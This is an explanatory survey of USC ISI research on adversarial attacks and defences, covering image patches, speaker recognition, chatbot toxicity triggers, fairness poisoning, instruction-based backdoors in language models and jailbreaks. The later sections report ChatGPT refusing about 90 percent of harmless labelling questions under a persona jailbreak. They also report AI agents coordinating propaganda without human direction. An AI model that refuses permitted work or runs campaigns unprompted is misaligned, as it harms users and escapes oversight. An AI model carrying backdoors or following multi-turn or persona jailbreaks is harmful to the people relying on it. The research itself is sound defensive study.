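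An object detection model finds objects and draws boxes around them, and researchers score it by average precision. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, an adversarial patch lowered this score from 49.2 to 6.5 percent. PatchZero raised it to 41.5 percent, or 35.1 percent under an adaptive attack. A patch detector trained only on square patches also helped against diamonds, octagons and rectangles. These shapes lowered the undefended model's score from 27.33 percent to zero, but with the detector the score was 20.67 percent.

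The video test used adaptive attacks throughout. With patches covering 10 percent of each frame, the strongest attack reduced accuracy from 94.55 percent to zero without a defense and to 76.24 percent with PatchZero. Because processing video takes a lot of computation, the team tested only 202 randomly chosen clips, which gives a margin of error of about six points. The attacks also ran for 20 steps, compared with 100 on still images, so the video results are weaker evidence.

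Xu and colleagues show three ways in which PatchZero fails:

- The detector misses a patch whose texture resembles the background.
- It finds the patch but leaves some pixels at the edge, and these are enough to mislead the classifier.
- The patch covers the main object, so painting over it removes what the classifier needed to see.

Better detection could fix the first two but not the third. The missed patch is the most worrying, because the defense assumes that patches look unnatural and an attacker could try to make one that looks natural. All the attacks altered digital images. A printed patch has to work under changing light and from different angles, which limits the attacker, but it may also differ from the digital patches used to train a detector.

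### Recognizing speakers under attack

ISI researchers also studied speaker recognition. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compared FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on a network that identifies which of a fixed group of people is speaking. The attacks added small changes directly to the sound wave. The recordings were 100 hours of speech from 251 people reading audiobooks aloud, taken from the LibriSpeech collection.

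The strongest attacks reduced accuracy from 94 percent to zero. They could change the sound wave by at most 0.002, which left the speech with roughly 1,000 times as much power as the added noise, so a listener would probably notice little.

The team tried three defenses: adversarial training with FGSM, adversarial training with PGD, and a method that penalizes the network during training if its output changes sharply when the input barely changes. PGD training did best, with about 43 percent accuracy under attack. It probably beat FGSM training because its training examples were more harmful, as later figures from Pal and colleagues suggest. However, the team had trained only against attacks that limit the largest change to any one sound sample, and PGD training protected poorly against a Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the overall size of the change instead. DARPA had pointed out this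 weakness.

Jati and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. This matters less than it would for PatchZero. Adversarial training adds no separate component, so an ordinary white-box attack already computes its gradient through the entire defended model.

In the follow-up, Pal and colleagues strengthened the training attack by combining three goals: raising the usual loss, pushing the network's outputs for a batch of recordings away from their original values, and making the most similar-sounding wrong speaker outscore the right one. Training against this attack modestly raised accuracy under 40-step PGD, from 75.55 to 78.84 percent. The whole setup was stronger than in the first study, possibly because of longer training, with 99.55 percent accuracy before any attack. When the team tested larger changes, up to five times the cap used in training, accuracy approached zero.

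The second study also checked whether the defense worked only by hiding the gradient. If it did, one would expect attacks built on other networks to do more damage than direct ones, and FGSM to do more than PGD. Instead, direct attacks did far more damage, and PGD did more than FGSM. The improvement therefore seems real, but only for small changes to clean recordings of 251 known readers. Neither study trained a model on one collection of voices and tested it on another, which is the kind of test that BATL's color-camera detectors failed.

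USC's publicity for the first study went beyond its experiments. Druhora (2021), in *Stopping Deepfake Voices*, discusses cloned voices and states that the group showed attacks "over the air". A cloned voice imitates a person well enough to fool both listeners and machines, but Jati and colleagues made small changes to real recordings. Their published code, *gard adversarial speaker id*, alters digital files and doesn't play them through a loudspeaker. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, still describe this kind of attack, in which people can't hear the changes, as a serious danger to both speech recognition and speaker verification.

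The funding for the speaker research is only partly clear. Druhora credits the Department of Defense, and the word "gard" in the name of the code suggests DARPA's GARD program. Wael AbdAlmageed, who led LR2, is a coauthor, and ISI lists the 2021 journal version among its publications. But neither the 2020 preprint nor the follow-up names a funder, so LR2 is a likely but unconfirmed source of the money. LR2's budget presumably paid for more than a patch defense, but HigherGov's record of the award lists no publications, so readers have to trace the project's results through acknowledgments like the one in PatchZero.

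### When attackers adapt

Defenses against adversarial examples have a poor record. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen published at leading machine learning conferences and got past all of them, reducing accuracy substantially below what the inventors had reported. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. Almost all the inventors had tested adaptive attacks, but many had reused one that defeated an earlier defense without tailoring it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried and needed no new techniques.

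Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the 100 percent failure rate can't be applied to every defense. But it does mean that a research team's own adaptive test is weak evidence by itself. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that defenses for image classifiers often work against particular kinds of attack but that none covers them all, whereas GARD had sought defenses against broad classes of attack.

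PatchZero's tests address part of the objection. Xu and colleagues attacked the detector and classifier together, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend, and reported a large drop in accuracy. But they tested the detector with the same kind of adaptive attack they had used to train it, so the results don't show how well it would work against other kinds.

An attack tuned to PatchZero might well push accuracy below 55 percent. In the paper's own table, AutoPGD did more damage than PGD to the undefended classifier, even with a smaller cap on pixel changes (0.3 compared with 1.0), but adaptive AutoPGD did much less damage than adaptive PGD against PatchZero. The best attack on an undefended classifier is therefore not necessarily the best way past the detector.

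Recent USC work on speech shows how much can depend on the smooth function in BPDA. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026), partly funded by IARPA, tested whether compressing a recording removes adversarial changes before a speech recognizer processes it. A neural codec compresses sound by replacing pieces of it with the nearest entries in a learned list. This choice is discrete and has no useful gradient, so the attacker again needs a smooth substitute to calculate one. The usual BPDA attack calculates the gradient as if the codec left the sound unchanged.

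Compression did very well against BPDA, but probably because the attack was weak. With one codec, the recognizer Whisper got 7.10 percent of words wrong under BPDA, compared with 10.53 percent under an attack that ignored the codec and could make changes only a fifth as large. An attacker who knows more and can make larger changes should do at least as well. Prescott and colleagues then built an attack that replaced the hard choice with a weighted average of nearby entries. It caused substantially more errors when the codec compressed the sound strongly or moderately, and it largely removed the apparent advantage of moderate compression.

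PatchZero's S-shaped curve approximates the real cutoff much more closely than "no change" approximates a codec, so its test may have been fairer. The speech result still shows that passing one BPDA attack doesn't prove that a defense is robust. A more convincing test of PatchZero would try several substitutes for the cutoff and search for patches that resemble natural textures.

Random noise can also make a defense look stronger than it is. In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues added noise to a compact representation of the speech and rebuilt the sound from it. They worked in USC's electrical engineering department rather than at ISI. Under a strong PGD attack, the defense lowered the share of wrong words from 87.9 to 52.4 percent. When the attacker averaged the gradient over five runs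 to cancel out the noise, the share rose to 63.3 percent. A transcript with that many errors would be useless for most purposes, though Mehlman and colleagues call the defense fairly strong.

The best evidence for cleaning up speech comes from another GARD team, at Johns Hopkins University. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) added random noise and regenerated the voice with a vocoder, a network that turns a compact description of speech back into sound. Speaker recognition averaged 93 percent accuracy under adaptive attacks, compared with 52 percent without a defense. The undefended average is fairly high because it includes weak attacks that did little harm. For stronger PGD-type attacks, the improvement exceeded 90 points. The vocoder is differentiable, so the team could calculate exact gradients through it as well as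 approximate ones, and the result can't be explained by a poor approximation.

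## What has ISI found about attacks on language models and on fairness?

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness or a sound sample by a tiny amount, but not a word, so the small gradient steps of PGD don't work directly on text. The attacker can use the gradient to choose which words to try, but then has to swap them in and test the result. Readers can also see every swap, so researchers usually ask whether the altered text reads naturally.

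A chatbot has no single right reply to give, so an attacker may aim for an insulting reply instead of a wrong label. ISI researchers have also studied attackers who want a model to treat one group of people worse than another. Some attacks change the text given to a trained model, while others, called data poisoning, corrupt the examples it learns from.

### Drawing toxic replies from a chatbot

Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, built on an older attack that searches for a trigger, a short phrase that makes a model produce toxic text. Three of the four researchers were at ISI and the fourth was at Meta. The older attack starts with a meaningless placeholder phrase and keeps replacing its words to increase

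$$f = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1};\, t, \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is a set of toxic texts, $y_i$ is the $i$-th word of one of them, $t$ is the trigger and $\theta$ again stands for the parameters. The sum measures how likely the model is to produce the toxic texts given the trigger. The search stops when no replacement increases the sum.

The triggers usually don't make sense, because nothing in this formula requires them to. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, averaged about 10 million for these triggers and 39 for ordinary chatbot conversation, so simple software could filter them out. ISI's version searches for only one trigger word, then has a chatbot write ten messages that contain the word and fit the conversation so far. The attacker uses toxicity classifiers to help choose one. This lowered the perplexity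 to about 160.

The team tested the attacks on DialoGPT, a small chatbot model, in 100 ten-turn conversations, with the attack on the third turn. Human raters judged about 20 percent of the replies toxic after each type of attack. They also rated ISI's messages as more fluent and relevant than the older triggers, so ISI's attack was harder to spot and not much weaker.

"Imperceptible" in the paper's title means that the attacker's message fits the conversation, though it can still be offensive. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker sends the most toxic of the ten candidates. These messages averaged 0.61 on Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service, and the team counted anything above 0.5 as toxic, so a filter on incoming messages would stop many of them. When the attacker sent the least toxic candidate instead, the chatbot's replies averaged 0.11 in toxicity, compared with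 0.21 under the strongest attack.

ISI's defense checks the chatbot's own reply before sending it:

1. A classifier called Toxic-bert decides whether the draft reply is toxic.
2. If it is, an explanation tool finds the word in the draft that contributed most to the verdict.
3. Another tool finds the word in the attacker's message that did most to produce that word.
4. The software hides the attacker's word, and the chatbot writes a new reply. The process repeats until Toxic-bert accepts the result.

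These explanations can be tested in practice, unlike the sentences from ISI's fake-face detector, because hiding the wrong word is unlikely to improve the reply.

The defense removed every reply that Toxic-bert rated toxic, usually after hiding a single word. This is weak evidence that the defense works, because the process runs until Toxic-bert no longer rates the reply toxic. A better test used 100,000 prompts from a public collection that can lead the language model GPT-2 to write toxic text. One round of the defense reduced the number of toxic outputs by 81 percent according to Toxic-bert, 31 percent according to Perspective API and 23 percent according to a third classifier. The team had found that Perspective API's ratings matched people's most closely, so 31 percent is probably the most realistic figure.

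An older defense answers every attack by proposing a random safe topic. It also eliminated all replies that Toxic-bert classified as toxic, but human raters found its replies much less relevant, though they saw only 27 conversations for each defense. Attacks the researchers wrote by hand succeeded 10 percent of the time, and one round of masking reduced the toxic replies to them by 70 percent.

Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that the defense may fail when no single word makes a sentence toxic. They did not test it against an adaptive attacker, who would try to write such sentences.

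### Poisoning a classifier to make it unfair

Two years earlier, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, studied attackers who add false records to a classifier's training data. An attacker might do this to discredit a government agency by making its model look biased, or to profit from skewed loan decisions. Three of the study's four researchers also belonged to ISI.

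The team measured unfairness in two ways. Writing $\hat{Y}=+1$ for a favorable prediction, $Y=+1$ for a favorable true label, and $a$ and $d$ for the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, the measures are

$$\mathrm{SPD} = |P(\hat{Y}=+1 \mid a) - P(\hat{Y}=+1 \mid d)|$$

$$\mathrm{EOD} = |P(\hat{Y}=+1 \mid a, Y=+1) - P(\hat{Y}=+1 \mid d, Y=+1)|$$

The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the difference between two groups' rates of favorable answers. If a bank's model approves 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women, SPD is 0.20. The equality of opportunity difference (EOD) compares those rates only among people who deserve a favorable answer. If the model approves 80 percent of the creditworthy applicants in both groups, EOD is zero even though SPD is still 0.20.

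In an anchoring attack, the attacker picks real people from the data and surrounds them with false records that have the opposite label. For example, the attacker adds records that closely resemble a man with bad credit but labels them "good credit", and does the reverse for a woman with good credit. Training on these records shifts the classifier's decision boundary in favor of men. The attacker can pick targets at random or choose people with many similar neighbors, so that each false record affects more people.

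The influence attack on fairness calculates where to put the false records. It tries to maximize

$$E + \lambda U, \qquad U = \frac{(g_1 - m)\,s_1 + \dots + (g_N - m)\,s_N}{N}$$

The term $E$ grows with the model's ordinary errors, and $U$ measures unfairness across $N$ people. The number $g_i$ marks person $i$'s group, $m$ is the average of these marks, and $s_i$ is the person's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the favorable side. $U$ grows as group membership becomes more strongly associated with favorable decisions. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives unfairness relative to errors.

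The team tested the attacks on three public datasets, with gender as the protected trait: German credit records, records used to predict whether Florida defendants would reoffend, and a survey used to predict whether someone had ever taken cocaine. The influence attack on fairness increased unfairness the most. Anchoring usually did more harm than an earlier fairness attack by other researchers and typically reduced accuracy only slightly. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy did so very well but had much less effect on fairness. An organization that monitors only its model's accuracy could therefore miss an attack on fairness.

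These attackers had unusual advantages. They could add up to one false record for every real one, which few outsiders could do. The influence attack also uses the test data to place its records, so it assumes an attacker who knows the model and the people it will be used on. It makes many copies of just two false records. These had to pass an anomaly detector, but a check for duplicates would presumably find them. The team left open whether existing defenses against poisoning would protect fairness.

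DARPA supported both this study and the one on toxic replies, under agreements separate from the one for LR2.

### Backdoors and political slant in language models

Poisoned data can also give a language model a backdoor. The model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Muhao Chen's research group studied such attacks and defenses, but its connection with ISI is loose. Chen was in ISI's Artificial Intelligence Division in 2021, according to Abu-Zahra's *ISI talented early career researchers recognized again by NSF*. UC Davis' *New Assistant Professor Aims to Make AI Safe and Secure* reports that Chen founded the group at USC before moving to the University of California, Davis. The group's two papers from 2023 list Chen at Davis and one coauthor at USC, and neither mentions ISI.

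In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) examined instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on tasks paired with written instructions. Developers often collect these instructions from the public, so an attacker could contribute some. The attacker in this study changes only the instructions, not the examples or their correct labels. A person checking the data would have trouble noticing, and changing the instructions for as little as 1 percent of the examples can be enough for the attack to work.

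The team counted an attack as successful when the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label on a test item that should have received a different one. Across four text classification datasets, the best instruction attack succeeded 95.36 percent of the time on average, compared with 45.97 percent for the best attack that altered the examples themselves. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor. Further training on other data did not easily remove it. Training on human feedback and showing the model clean worked examples helped somewhat.

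The group's defense, in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, relies on triggers being easier to learn than the real task. It trains the main model together with a small, shallow one that tends to learn the trigger. Their predictions combine as

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \beta \log b)$$

Here $p$ holds the main model's probabilities for the possible labels, $b$ holds the shallow model's, and $\beta$ sets the shallow model's weight. Suppose a poisoned example has two possible labels, the main model gives each 50 percent, and the shallow model has detected the trigger and gives the attacker's label 99 percent. With $\beta = 1$, the combined probability of that label is 99 percent. The training loss is 0.01, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone, so the example does little to teach the main model the trigger. After training, the developer discards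 the shallow model. A further step limits the damage from examples that the attacker has mislabeled.

On movie reviews with several kinds of trigger mixed together, the attack succeeded 96.84 percent of the time without a defense, 49.64 percent with the best earlier defense and 12.65 percent with the best version of this defense. A model with no backdoor gave the attacker's label 20.61 percent of the time because it misclassified some reviews. The defense therefore seems to have removed the backdoor almost entirely, and accuracy was about 1.4 points lower than the clean model's. But the triggers in these tests were in the reviews, so the results don't show whether the defense would stop poisoned instructions.

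It is also hard to find a backdoor in a model that someone else has trained. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) described new research on the problem as "laying the groundwork for a practical scanner".

Training data can also change a model's behavior without any trigger. Blumenthal, in *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*, reports that ISI's Kristina Lerman and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-7B on politically slanted examples. As few as 100 examples could change a model's slant, even on subjects the examples did not cover. GPT-3.5 was more susceptible than Llama 2-7B. A campaign can openly retrain its own copy of a model to make a partisan chatbot. The method becomes an attack when someone secretly adds the examples to another organization's training data.

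### Harmless rewording and jailbreaks

A model can also change its answer when nobody is trying to deceive it. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), Salinas and Morstatter of ISI tested 24 versions of the prompts for 11 tasks, such as judging whether a comment was toxic or a tweet sarcastic. They used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2. Some versions only added a greeting or asked for a different output format. Others added a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing. People often add jailbreaks when they use models to label sensitive material, such as hate speech. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all the tasks.

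| Change to the prompt | ChatGPT | Llama 2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer as a Python list) | 78.6 | 65.0 |
| "Hello." at the start | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| "Thank you." at the end | 78.0 | 64.4 |
| Answer in XML | 74.4 | 56.2 |
| Jailbreak that bans the wording of refusals | 67.1 | 56.5 |
| Jailbreak that assigns an "evil" persona | 60.4 | 18.0 |
| Jailbreak that assigns an amoral persona | 6.3 | 55.0 |

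Adding one space to the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, but accuracy fell by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. That is a net loss of roughly 10 to 20 correct answers, so nearly as many answers must have become right as became wrong. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation, because hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even with randomness set to zero. The answers that changed were not generally on the items that people found ambiguous. For the toxic comments, the strongest correlations showed fewer changes on the more ambiguous items.

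ChatGPT scored 6.3 percent with the amoral persona, mostly because it refused to answer. It gave no valid answer to about 90 percent of the questions, although they were innocuous. Salinas and Morstatter suspect that OpenAI had trained it to reject that jailbreak, in which case the safeguard was working but also blocked legitimate users. ChatGPT refused less than 3 percent of the time with the jailbreak that bans the wording of refusals, but more of its answers were wrong.

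None of the 24 versions is an adversarial example, because nobody searched for the most damaging wording. For someone labeling data, the main risk is that another researcher with a slightly different prompt gets different labels. A majority vote across output formats raised accuracy slightly, to 79.9 percent for ChatGPT and 69.3 percent for Llama 2-70B.

Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to small edits. *FLUKE* (2025), a robustness test from outside ISI, edits the text the model judges but not the instructions. In its sentiment task, spelling edits changed none of GPT-5's labels, while geographical edits changed 4 percent. The margin of error on the 4 percent figure is wide, from 1.6 to 9.8 percent.

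### Recent work

*ISI at ACL 2025* (Cohen, 2025) lists ten ISI papers at a leading conference on language processing, one of which is about attacking language models. In that paper, *RED QUEEN* (2024), Yifan Jiang, ISI's Jay Pujara and four coauthors spread a jailbreak over several turns of conversation. The attacker hides the harmful purpose, for example by claiming to want to prevent a crime while asking how someone would commit it.

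The attack outperformed earlier ones on nine of ten models, by 2 to 64 percent. Older multi-turn attacks generally did worse than carefully constructed single prompts, so extra turns alone don't explain the improvement. The researchers attribute the attack's success to models' limited ability to infer what other people intend. They also propose a defense that, according to Cohen, keeps models safe without hurting their performance. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates may not apply to current ones.

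A 2026 USC study of attacks by language models, listed in ISI's *Research News*, found that AI agents can coordinate propaganda campaigns without human direction.
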